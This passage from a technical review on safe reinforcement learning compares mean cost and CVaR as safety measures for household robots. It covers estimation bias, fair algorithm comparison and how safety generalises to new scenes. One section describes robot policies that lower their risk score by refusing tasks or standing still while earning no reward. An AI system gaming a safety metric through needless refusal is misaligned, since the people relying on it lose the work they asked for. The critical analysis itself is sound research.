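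This argument supports measuring the tail, but it doesn't single out CVaR at α = 0.1. People also bear frequent small costs, and policy B, which has the better CVaR in the mug example, bumps into something in every rollout. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that the right measure depends on its use. An insurer setting a premium needs the CVaR because the size of the losses matters, while a company that must guarantee a maximum accident probability for a self-driving car needs a quantile. A buyer who cares about both frequent small costs and rare large ones can set separate limits on the mean and the tail.

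### Comparing algorithms

Researchers who compare algorithms want to know which one produces the most useful robot at a given level of safety. The harm to people nearby matters little to this question, because a developer doesn't have to deploy the first policy an algorithm produces and can change the limit and train again.

Gneiting's objection does apply here. If researchers use the same limit d for the mean cost in one algorithm and the CVaR in another, they impose a much stricter requirement on the second. The result is useful to someone who would enter the same number in both programs, but it can't show that training on mean cost is unable to control the tail.

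The mismatch can also put the algorithm with the stricter limit at a disadvantage, because a policy that may incur more cost can usually earn more reward. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested PPO with a multiplier on four navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. The policies kept their mean cost near the limit of 15, but their cost exceeded 15 in 30–35% of episodes. They earned the most reward in the three tasks of the main comparison, which the paper attributes to their higher rate of violations.

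The paper therefore treats a comparison of rewards as fair only if both methods meet the same limit on the probability of exceeding 15. On one task, both WCSAC and the paper's own method, QCPO, met that limit, and QCPO got more reward. But WCSAC was trained with a CVaR limit, which is stricter than the probability limit used in the comparison. One could object that this is unfair to WCSAC, just as one could object to using a CVaR test on a method trained to limit mean cost.

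### Deciding whether to deploy

A buyer wants to know whether a particular policy is safe enough, which doesn't depend on whether its algorithm had a fair chance. Gneiting's argument still gives the buyer a reason to publish the CVaR limit before developers start training. Learning of the limit late doesn't make a developer's robot any safer, though the developer may deserve more time to meet it.

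The buyer also has to decide who must prove what. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) discuss the same question for banks in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. A bank's risk model traditionally passes unless the data show it is wrong. In one of their simulations, tests of this kind accepted a simplistic model although a better-informed one was available. They suggest that banks could instead have to show that their model is better than a standard one, much as drug makers have to show that a medicine works.

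For a robot, the equivalent rule is to assume that the CVaR is above the limit until test rollouts make that implausible. Suppose the limit is 5. Policy B has a CVaR of 4.5. With 20 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.49 and a rough 95% upper bound is 5.3, so the policy fails. With 300 rollouts, the bound falls to 4.7, so it passes.

WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 had a CVaR of 14.3 over the worst 30 of 300 runs, just within its limit of 15. The other 270 runs had almost no cost, so the VaR was probably close to zero. The standard error would then be at least 2.5, and the upper bound on the CVaR would be over 18. Under this rule, even the policy trained on the same kind of measure as the test would need more evidence before deployment.

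### Is CVaR itself a bad score?

Gneiting also proves that CVaR is not *elicitable*, which seems to count against it. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring function, which compares a forecast with an observed outcome, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a function for the mean, and the weighted loss used to train quantile critics is one for VaR.

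The two scenes from the earlier pooling example prove this. Each scene had a CVaR of 8, but the two pooled had a CVaR of 10. If a suitable scoring function existed, a forecast of 8 would have the lowest expected score in each scene. The expected score in the pool is the average of the scenes' expected scores, so 8 would also be the best forecast there, but the correct answer is 10.

*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) describes doubts about whether anyone can test CVaR forecasts against data at all. There are ways around the problem. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that once the VaR is fixed, the CVaR of a continuous distribution is just the mean of the costs beyond it, so an evaluator can check the two in turn. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair if the distributions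 have finite means and a unique VaR. With v as the forecast of the VaR and e > 0 as the forecast of the CVaR, one of their scoring functions, rewritten for costs, is

S = [v + (C − v)₊/α]/e + ln e.

The expression in square brackets comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so its lowest expected value, K, is the CVaR. The sum K/e + ln e is smallest when e = K, so the best forecast of the CVaR is its true value.

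This is useful for comparing safety critics. For policy A, a Gaussian critic with the correct mean and standard deviation would forecast a VaR of 7.8 and a CVaR of 9.9, for an average score of 3.81. A critic that forecast the true values, 3 and 15, would get a better score of 3.71. A critic that forecasts only the CVaR can't be compared this way because, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes, only joint estimates of VaR and CVaR are comparable.

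Ranking policies doesn't require a scoring function of this kind. The evaluator runs each policy, averages its worst rollouts and compares the results, without forecasting anything. Variance isn't elicitable on its own either, yet an engineer can measure which of two machines is more variable. Fissler and colleagues agree that elicitability matters for comparing forecasts but not for checking whether one model's estimates are correct. The result restricts how researchers can compare predictions of tail cost, but gives no reason to think a CVaR score is unfair to a policy.

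### A comparison at equal CVaR

The example of the mug robot, which can behave carefully, steadily or recklessly, shows what changes when algorithms are compared fairly. The table lists the best policy under each constraint, with α = 0.1.

| Constraint | Best policy | Reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 2 | Reckless in 10% of rollouts, otherwise careful | 5.5 | 20 |
| CVaR at most 2 | Always steady | 5.4 | 2 |
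| Mean at most 0.2 | Reckless in 1% of rollouts, otherwise careful | 5.05 | 2 |

The third row shows that a limit on the mean can reach the same CVaR as a CVaR constraint, but with 0.35 less reward. That difference in reward is the CVaR constraint's advantage here, and it would disappear if the steady behaviour were not available. The first two rows alone wrongly suggest that only a CVaR constraint can control the tail, and that it does so for a loss of 0.1 in reward.

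With learned policies, the comparison takes more work:

1. **Announce the test.** Before training, fix α, the CVaR limit d, the measure of success and the kinds of scenes. The scenes matter a great deal. When Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of hazards in one task from one to eight without changing the algorithm's settings, the CVaR went from 41 to 177 while the reward stayed near 27. (They trained only one policy for each number of hazards.)
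2. **Vary the mean limit.** Train the mean-limited algorithm at several limits between αd and d. For d = 15 and α = 0.1, these could be 1.5, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Only the strictest of these guarantees a CVaR within d, but a looser one may be enough and leave more reward.
3. **Give both algorithms the same effort.** The CVaR-limited algorithm should get as many settings, training runs and training steps. It may also need a limit other than 15, because its critic can overestimate or underestimate the tail.
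4. **Choose on validation scenes.** For each algorithm, keep the setting with the most reward among those whose CVaR is within d. Choosing on the test scenes would favour settings that happened to be lucky there.
5. **Compare on held-out scenes.** The chosen policies will rarely have exactly the same CVaR, so plot reward against CVaR for every setting and compare the two curves at the same CVaR.

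A straight line between two points on this plot is slightly too optimistic. A robot that chooses between two policies at random before each rollout can get their average reward, but its CVaR will be at least the average of their CVaRs and often higher.

### Studies that come close

Yang and colleagues did not run this comparison. They gave every constrained algorithm a limit of 15 and did not try the mean limit of 1.5 that would have guaranteed a CVaR within 15. (Their training uses discounted costs, so the number in the program would have been about 0.15.)

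A mean-cost limit of 1.5 would have allowed the policy that WCSAC found at α = 0.1, which had a mean cost of 1.4. Going by these measurements, the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward as WCSAC's, though SAC with a multiplier might not have found such a policy. The published results show that WCSAC controlled the tail better when both methods had the same nominal limit. Without a test of SAC with a multiplier at 1.5, they don't show whether WCSAC needed a CVaR constraint to do so.

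*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) compared PPO with a multiplier on mean cost and PPO with a CVaR constraint at α = 0.5. In both simulated tasks, the CVaR version earned more reward at a lower mean cost. This comparison is hardly unfair to the policy trained on mean cost, since it uses the same measure. But because it reports mean cost, it doesn't establish which version would earn more reward at the same CVaR.

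Tetteh and Fleming come closest with the stricter mean limits that brought their running robots' CVaR within 25, though they trained only one policy per setting. They also replaced the CVaR penalty in their method, OQ-SAC, with a mean-cost penalty of the same weight. On both tasks where they tried this, the mean-cost version met the CVaR limit in all three training runs. It also earned more reward than the CVaR version on one of them, the hopper.

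On a third task, a running ant, SAC with a multiplier met the CVaR limit without any tightening:

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier on mean cost | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the buyer's limit is 25, both policies are acceptable and the mean-limited one gets more reward, though the difference is smaller than the variation between OQ-SAC's training runs and could be due to chance. The results still suggest that policies trained on mean cost can be competitive on a tail score in tasks where a robot can be both fast and safe.

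No method in the study brought the CVaR down to 25 or below on the navigation tasks, so the methods cannot be compared at that level there. Researchers can instead compare the CVaRs of policies with similar rewards, which Tetteh and Fleming call a comparison at "held return".

### A robot that does nothing

A robot that never leaves its charging station has a mean cost of zero and a CVaR of zero at every α, so neither score means much without a measure of task success.

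A robot can also improve its score by refusing tasks. Suppose policy A refuses half of all requests at random and handles the rest as before. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 15 to 8.75. If it refuses 90%, the CVaR falls to 2, although each attempt to fetch a mug is just as dangerous.

Something similar happened in a pushing task that Tetteh and Fleming used:

| Method | Reward | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
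| SAC with a multiplier | 0.0 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 204 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.6 | 396 |

SAC with a multiplier is the best of the three by CVaR alone, but it earned no reward. PPO had by far the worst tail and was the only one with a positive average reward.

A buyer can prevent this by setting a minimum success rate and choosing the policy with the lowest CVaR among those that meet it. A robot could still meet that minimum on average by working in easy homes and standing still in difficult ones, so the buyer should also check success in each type of home. Tetteh and Fleming measure how often a policy is safe and earns a high reward in the same episode. On one button-pressing task, OQ-SAC did both in only 7% of episodes.

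Leaving failed rollouts out of the CVaR would make the evaluation worse. If a robot knocked over a shelf and never brought the mug, the score would omit its worst run.

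## Why can a CVaR optimised on a finite scene set look better than it is?

A developer who expects a policy to be tested on CVaR can train on CVaR, but only on a finite scene set. The CVaR measured on those scenes will usually be too low. Even for a policy fixed in advance, the CVaR of a sample is on average below the true CVaR. Training adds to this bias because it selects policies with low estimates, some of which are low by luck.

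### Bias in the estimate

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains the first error. For a fixed threshold η, the average of η + (C − η)₊/α over n scenes is an unbiased estimate of its true expectation. The sample CVaR, however, uses whichever η makes this average smallest on the data at hand. Writing F̂(η) for the average,

E[min over η of F̂(η)] ≤ min over η of E[F̂(η)] = true CVaR.

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, reach the same result from the fact that the CVaR of pooled samples is never below the average of their separate CVaRs. The true cost distribution is in effect a pool of all the samples a developer might have drawn, so its CVaR is never below the average sample CVaR. The sample mean does not have this bias because calculating it doesn't involve fitting a threshold.

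Suppose a rollout costs 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. With 20 scenes, the tail contains two rollouts. The sample CVaR is 10 if at least two rollouts cost 10, 5 if one does and 0 if none does, so it averages 7.4 across samples. Samples with too many bad rollouts can't offset those with too few, because the sample CVaR never exceeds 10. With 200 scenes, the average rises to 9.2.

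Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this bias is at most a constant times B/√(αn), where B is the highest possible cost. The bias can be much smaller. When they trained image classifiers on small random batches, the resulting error was negligible even with ten images per batch.

Computing risk from a distribution fitted to the costs also underestimates it systematically, as Pitera and Schmidt (2016) show in *Unbiased estimation of risk*. They derive exact corrections for normal distributions. For very small α, Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, correct the bias of a generalised Pareto fit, and their estimator outperformed competing estimators in finite samples.

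### Choosing a policy on the same scenes

The second error comes from taking another minimum, this time over policies:

E[min over π of sample CVaR(π)] ≤ min over π of E[sample CVaR(π)] ≤ min over π of true CVaR(π).

The first inequality is the selection effect and the second is the bias from fitting η. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the selection effect, commonly called the optimizer's curse, from Jensen's inequality. The curse also affects training on mean cost. More data reduces the error, but *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) found that it often shrinks slowly and can still matter in large samples.

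A CVaR constraint has the same weakness. Training maximises reward over policies whose estimated CVaR is at most d, and some of those policies meet this limit only because the scene set happened to suit them.

### An example with 200 scenes

Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good policies, running each once in each of 200 scenes. Their costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. At α = 0.05, each policy's estimated CVaR is the mean of its ten highest costs. If the estimation errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true CVaR.

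| | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 7.99 |
| Standard error | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Bias from fitting η | 0 | −0.09 |
| Selection effect | −0.26 | −1.65 |
| Average score of the selected policy | 1.74 | 6.25 |

The selected policy looks 13% better than it is when judged by the mean, and 22% better when judged by the CVaR. Almost all of the CVaR error comes from selection. The selected policy would nearly always appear to meet a CVaR limit of 7, although all 20 policies break it.

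In practice, the policies' errors are correlated because all the policies face the same scenes. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the selection effect. But training compares far more than 20 policies. With 1,000 policies with independent errors, the lowest estimate would be about 3.2 standard errors too low. Repeating the rollouts in the same 200 scenes averages out slips and random actions, but the selected policy can still be unusually well suited to those scenes.

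In this example the developer gets an inaccurate score but not a worse robot. When the policies differ, noise can also lead the developer to choose the wrong one. Suppose two policies have exponential costs with means of 2 and 2.25, so the second also has the higher CVaR. With independent errors, a developer who compares sample CVaRs picks the worse policy about 23% of the time. Comparing sample means reduces this to 12%, so here the mean is the better guide even for someone who cares only about the CVaR. But the mean and CVaR rank policies A and B from the mug example differently, so more data would only make a developer who compares means more likely to pick the one with the worse tail.

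Running the selected policy in 200 new scenes removes the selection effect and leaves only the small bias from fitting η. Predictions from a learned model are less reliable than new runs. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. Evaluations based on predictive models still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%. The paper also shows that using separate data to choose and judge a policy doesn't solve the problem if the model's predictions are biased. A developer who scores policies with a world model or a safety critic runs a similar risk.

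### Evidence from finance

Researchers studied this problem in investment before they studied it in robotics. In investment, a portfolio's weights correspond to the policy, months of market data to the scenes, and the loss to the cost. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated markets with five assets so they could compare the CVaR an investor saw in the data with the true CVaR. They drew 50 data sets for each of three lengths: 50, 200 and 400 months. In one market, returns were normally distributed. In the other two, each month also had a 5% chance of a shock to all five assets at once, with an exponential tail in one market and a power-law tail in the other.

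The table shows the ranges over the 50 data sets at α = 0.01. The investor knew each asset's true average return and required 0.4% a month, so errors in estimating the mean did not affect the ranges. With 50 months of data, the sample CVaR is the loss in the worst month.

| Market | Months | CVaR the investor saw | True CVaR | True CVaR when minimising variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–5.9% | 6.2–9.4% | 6.1–6.9% |
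| Normal | 400 | 4.8–6.9% | 6.1–7.1% | 6.1–6.2% |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 10.5–49.6% | 27.4–106.1% | 27.2–29.9% |
| Exponential shocks | 400 | 19.0–39.4% | 27.3–33.9% | 27.2–27.5% |
| Power-law shocks | 50 | 4.7–9.2% | 11.2–17.8% | 11.1–12.4% |
| Power-law shocks | 400 | 8.5–12.9% | 11.1–13.0% | 11.1–11.8% |

With 50 months of normal returns, the highest CVaR any investor saw was below the lowest true CVaR, so every investor's portfolio looked safer than it was. The same happened in the power-law market. Lim and colleagues also found that the sample CVaR of randomly picked portfolios was slightly too low on average, while the sample CVaR of optimised portfolios was generally much further below the true value. This matches the small bias from fitting η and the larger bias from selection.

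Lim and colleagues conclude that heavier tails make the problem worse. With exponential shocks and 50 months of data, the highest true CVaR was almost four times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times in the normal market. With power-law shocks the ratio was only 1.6, so by this measure only the exponential market was clearly worse than the normal one.

Investors who minimised variance usually ended up with a lower true CVaR than those who minimised CVaR. In the normal market, both methods would choose the same portfolio with unlimited data, but variance is easier to estimate. In the power-law market without a required return, however, minimising CVaR gave a true CVaR of 9.9–11.8% with 400 months of data, compared with 9.8–15.8% for minimising variance. With 50 months, minimising variance was slightly better there too.

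Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how much data an investor needs when returns are normal and the portfolio is large. To get a true CVaR within 5% of the best possible, the investor needs 33 observations per asset at α = 0.1, 47 at α = 0.05 and 72 at α = 0.025. A portfolio of 100 assets at α = 0.025 would need 7,200 observations, or almost 29 years of daily data. As the observations per asset become too few, the CVaR measured on the sample falls to zero while the true CVaR grows without limit.

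These numbers don't translate directly into scenes per network parameter. The portfolios could bet unlimited amounts against an asset, which makes them unusually unstable, whereas a robot's cost has an upper limit. But a policy network has far more parameters than a portfolio has weights, so a very low CVaR on the training scenes is weak evidence of a good policy.

### Penalising uncertain estimates

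El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, propose to avoid portfolios whose estimates are unreliable. In a simulation with ten stocks, 250 days of data and α = 0.05, ordinary CVaR optimisation produced portfolios with the same daily return but true CVaRs anywhere from 1.3% to 4%. Their remedy still minimises the sample CVaR but adds two constraints, one on the estimated variance of the mean return and one on the estimated variance of the CVaR. The second is

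sample variance of (C − η)₊ / (α²n) ≤ U,

where U is a limit that the investor sets, for example by testing several values on data held back from the optimisation.

The results depended on the market. With normal returns, and with a heavier-tailed but symmetrical distribution, the constrained method did better than ordinary CVaR optimisation, but minimising variance did better still. With rare shocks to all the assets, the constrained method did best on average, while minimising variance was no better than ordinary CVaR optimisation. Robot costs, with many zeros and a few disasters, look more like the market with shocks. A robot developer could apply the same idea by penalising policies whose CVaR estimate has a large standard error. The penalty can't reveal a hazard missing from the scene set, because a policy with no recorded cost has an estimated variance of zero.

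### How many scenes does a guarantee need?

Generalisation bounds limit the gap between performance on the training data and true performance for every policy that training might choose. Lee and colleagues prove one for CVaR. If costs lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample and true CVaR of every policy differ by at most

(1/α) · { 2R + B[2 + √log(2/δ)]/√n }.

R measures how flexible the set of possible policies is. To compute it, we give each scene a random plus or minus sign and find the policy whose costs best match the signs. R is the average strength of that match over random draws of the signs, and it is high if almost any pattern of signs has some policy that fits it.

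The bound is proportional to 1/α and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenes, so halving α requires four times as many scenes to keep the bound the same. For 200 scenes, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 5.5B, even if R is zero. No error can exceed B, so a bound this large guarantees nothing. With R at zero, reducing the bound to 0.1B would take about 615,000 scenes, compared with about 1,500 for the mean (α = 1).

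The factor 1/α overstates the error when costs have a modest upper limit. At most a fraction α of rollouts exceed the VaR, each by at most B, so the variance of the excess is at most αB². Dividing its standard deviation by α√n gives a standard error of at most B/√(αn). This bound grows only with 1/√α, which is consistent with the αn rule for estimating the tail of a single policy. Published bounds differ in their dependence on α, and *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) describes several earlier ones as having a worse dependence than necessary.

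With heavy tails, the factor 1/α is unavoidable. Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that E[C^(1+λ)] is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. If a developer chooses the policy with the lowest sample CVaR from K candidates, its true CVaR exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

(4/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · [log(4K/δ)/n]^(λ/(1+λ)).

At λ = 1/2 the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many scenes. The number of candidates matters less. Increasing it from 20 to 1,000 at 95% confidence raises the bound by about 15% at λ = 1/2, and by less at smaller λ.

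Measured errors are often much smaller than these bounds. In the experiments in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), the gap between training and true CVaR shrank with more data, as predicted. The bound rose as the tail became smaller, but the measured gap did not rise consistently.

Overfitting still occurs in practice. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on small photographs, minimising the CVaR of the classification loss in each batch. After about 40 passes through the data, it did worse on test images than a network trained on the average loss, even when they scored both by CVaR. Minimising the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation matched or beat the best result from CVaR training and gave steadier results.

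### Preparing for a different mix of scenes

Concentrating on a few bad scenes also has a benefit. For a finite sample, Levy and colleagues write CVaR in terms of the adversary that can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely:

CVaR_α = max over q of Σᵢ qᵢCᵢ, where the weights qᵢ add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(αn).

With 200 scenes and α = 0.05, each scene normally has a weight of 1/200, which can be raised to at most 1/10. The weighted average cost is highest when the ten worst scenes have a weight of 1/10 each and the rest have none. A policy with a CVaR of 5 on these scenes therefore has a mean cost of at most 5 under any new mix of them in which no scene becomes more than 20 times as common.

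Suppose narrow kitchens make up 5% of the training scenes, and a buyer has only narrow kitchens. If the sample represents narrow kitchens well, a CVaR limit of 5 keeps the buyer's mean cost within 5. Limiting the mean cost over all training scenes to 5 would allow a cost of 100 in narrow kitchens.

Levy and colleagues trained models against reweighted data, using CVaR and a related measure, on a mix of handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On both datasets, this generalised better than training on the average loss. The contrast with Lee and colleagues' result suggests that the benefit depends on the model and the data, so a developer needs held-out scenes to check whether tail training has helped.

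### Zero cost on every training scene

The choice between mean and CVaR may stop mattering if the policy is flexible enough to reach zero cost in every training rollout. Costs are never negative, so the mean, the CVaR and the maximum over the training rollouts are each zero exactly when every rollout has zero cost. Lee and colleagues make this argument for models that can fit their training data perfectly. They also prove that if some model has zero true loss, their bound on the mean loss of a CVaR-trained model no longer grows as α shrinks.

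The two objectives then have the same best policies on the training scenes, but the choice of objective can still affect which of them training reaches first. Many policies can have zero cost in 200 scenes and behave differently elsewhere. A robot may also never reach zero cost, either because mugs sometimes slip whatever it does or because taking a little risk earns more reward. A positive cost limit doesn't penalise the remaining cost once the policy is within the limit.

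Zero cost in training is also weak evidence about the true tail. Even a policy with zero cost in 200 new scenes could fail in 1.5% of rollouts, and if each failure cost 100, the CVaR at α = 0.05 would be 30.

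## Do robot policies trained on a scene set keep their safety in new scenes?

Safety training only partly carries over to new scenes. When researchers changed the scenes, robots with safety training usually stayed much safer than robots without it, but their mean cost often rose above the limit used in training. Much less is known about tail cost, and no published experiment appears to compare how much CVaR worsens in new scenes for policies trained on mean cost and policies trained on CVaR.

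### Training on the measure and training on the scenes

A developer can prepare a policy for a test by training it on the evaluator's risk measure, such as CVaR at α = 0.1, or in the evaluator's scenes. Training on the measure is legitimate, though people often treat both as the same kind of cheating. Policies trained and tested on mean cost have always had the same advantage. Training in the test scenes makes the score unreliable under any measure, because the policy may have learned where the furniture stands in those homes.

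| | Tested in the training scenes | Tested in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test's measure | Yang and colleagues: WCSAC, trained and scored on CVaR in one fixed layout | Zhang and colleagues: mean cost, unseen houses. *ShieldVLA*: mean cost, new colours and lighting. Fan and colleagues: violation labels, new starting states. Tetteh and Fleming: CVaR-limited policies, new layouts |
| Trained on another measure | Yang and colleagues: SAC with a multiplier on mean cost, scored on CVaR in the same layout | Tetteh and Fleming: mean-limited policies scored on CVaR, new layouts |

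Tetteh and Fleming report CVaR results for new layouts, but their simulator normally also generates a new layout for each training episode. The policy then has no fixed scene set to overfit, so these results can't measure how much overfitting a fixed set would cause.

Studies also differ in how far their new scenes depart from the training scenes. Fan and colleagues moved objects slightly within familiar tasks, while Zhang and colleagues used unseen houses from the same generator. A rise in cost in either case suggests that the policy overfitted its training scenes. New colours or lighting can differ from anything the generator produced in training, and cost may then rise even for a policy trained on unlimited scenes of the original kind.

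### SafeVLA outside its training houses

Zhang and colleagues split their simulated houses 10:1 into training and test sets. In the unseen test houses, mean cost for object finding was 1.85, below the limit of 2.32.

They also trained a version with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes that had none of the special hazards, such as narrow corners and fragile collections:

| Training scenes | Mean cost in testing | Task success |
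|---|---|---|
| Varied houses with hazards | 1.854 | 86.5% |
| One-room scenes without hazards | 5.01 | 64.5% |

The second policy's cost was more than twice the limit and slightly higher than the 4.76 of a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward. But this experiment changed the variety of the scenes and the presence of hazards at the same time. A robot that never meets a lit stove in training can't learn to avoid one, however many rooms it sees. Training one policy in varied houses without hazards and another in single rooms with them would separate the two effects.

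Zhang and colleagues then tested the main policy with new wall and floor colours, new lighting, and new object materials. The table gives mean costs.

| Change | Object finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
| Colours | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.34 |
| Lighting | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.52 |
| Materials | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.24 |
| All three | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.50 |

(The paper's main results give 8.08 for fetching without changes, so one of the two figures is probably a typing error.)

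In object finding, every change raised the mean cost above the limit of 2.32, although it stayed far below the 12.4 that FLaRe had in unchanged houses. Success fell by only about four percentage points on average. In two of the three tasks, the mean cost was higher when only the colours changed than when everything changed, which suggests that a few bad rollouts strongly affect these means.

Changes to the instructions and camera images had similar effects. Changing the sentence structure raised the cost of object finding to 3.96, and flipping the images raised it to 3.54. Five of the six changes put the mean cost above the limit. The exception was scrambling the word order, which gave a cost of 1.29, but the robot then found the object in only 19.5% of rollouts.

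The policy's cost was lower in DivScene, a collection of 81 scene types that includes shops and hospitals, where it averaged 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. The policy succeeded 39% of the time, down from 86.5% in the original test houses, so its cost may be low partly because the robot gave up early. FLaRe succeeded about as often, at 37%, so comparing their costs is more informative than looking at either alone.

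Another test used five new kinds of violation, such as getting stuck in doorways, that GPT-4 had identified in recorded rollouts. The policy's total cost was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original safety rules already caught 95–100% of these violations, so this is weak evidence that the policy avoids hazards it was not trained on.

### ShieldVLA under new colours and lighting

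*ShieldVLA* repeats part of this test with its own method and SafeVLA, using colours and lighting that neither policy was trained on. The figures are mean costs over 200 episodes per variant.

| Task | Method | Unchanged | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a coloured ball | SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Drive to a coloured ball | ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
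| Navigate a home | SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Navigate a home | ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Fetch an object in a home | SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
| Fetch an object in a home | ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every condition, and in home navigation its cost fell. The paper attributes this to the safety critic, which supposedly becomes more cautious on unfamiliar images, so the gate switches to recovery earlier. This can't explain the test results, because the gate works only during training. Perhaps the policy learned to keep farther from obstacles, but the experiment doesn't test this.

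### Training on a benchmark's own safety labels

Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe rollouts, and used the same safety rules to label rollouts for training and to score the trained policy. The share of rollouts without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs (94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%).

Fan and colleagues randomly split the 50 official starting states for each of the ten tasks into 20 for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. They tested every policy on the same 200 episodes with the same random seeds. The tasks and safety rules were the same in training and testing, so this is a test of small changes within familiar scenes.

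Most of the problem lay in two tasks, which involve picking up a bowl that stands on a ramekin or next to a cookie box. The table counts successful but unsafe test rollouts:

| Policy | Those two tasks (40 rollouts) | Other eight tasks (160 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 5 |
| Training run 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Training run 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Training run 3 | 16 | 6 |

The same two tasks supplied 360 of the 607 training pairs, but training drew equally often from each of the nine tasks with pairs. The policy became safer on the two problem tasks. There is little sign of change on the others, but they had only five unsafe rollouts, so little improvement was possible. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the gain carries over to other groups of tasks or other kinds of violation.

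Starting states may matter as much as the training. The untrained π0.5 completed 75.5% of rollouts on these ten tasks without a violation in the main benchmark and 85.0% here, where the starting states and time limits were different. This 9.5-point difference is larger than the 5.8-point gain from training.

### Memorised scenes

These ten tasks belong to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with tiny shifts in where objects start. When they moved the objects further, success nearly collapsed for three policies that score well on the standard version. On one group of tasks, the success rate fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5.

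In these failures, the robot seems to repeat memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still carried out the usual task.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the policies.

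| Policy | Unchanged | Camera view | Robot's starting pose | Object layout | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 4.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

Fei and colleagues' layout results seem to contradict the collapse that Zhou and colleagues found because the layout category also includes scenes with only added distracting objects, which several policies handled well. Moving the target object caused a much larger drop, and Fei and colleagues likewise conclude that policies rely on memorised positions. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes the same weakness in scenes with several objects, where a policy can succeed because each object is always in the same place.

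Newer policies do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. π0.5 is 2.1 points behind on the changed tasks. New camera views and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

These results concern task success, not safety cost. A robot that reaches for a remembered position could knock over whatever now stands there, so memorisation probably raises cost in cluttered scenes. However, SafeVLA's results in DivScene show that success can fall sharply without a rise in cost.

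### Safe policies in unseen layouts

Two papers on safe reinforcement learning test policies on layouts unlike those used in training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies with obstacles and goals near the centre of the arena and tests them on layouts outside that distribution. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of training layout and moves the test layouts towards the edges. In both, the policy adapts to a new layout by using its record of recent experience, without changing the network. The 2025 paper also tests running robots at unseen target speeds, which it treats as an easier test because they come from the same range as the training speeds.

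*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a safety layer for simulated driving on its main road layout, where cars merge, and on three held-out layouts:

| Layout | Collisions without the layer | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Merging (main) | 14.76% | 1.88% |
| Motorway | 11.76% | 0.34% |
| Intersection | 6.18% | 0.49% |
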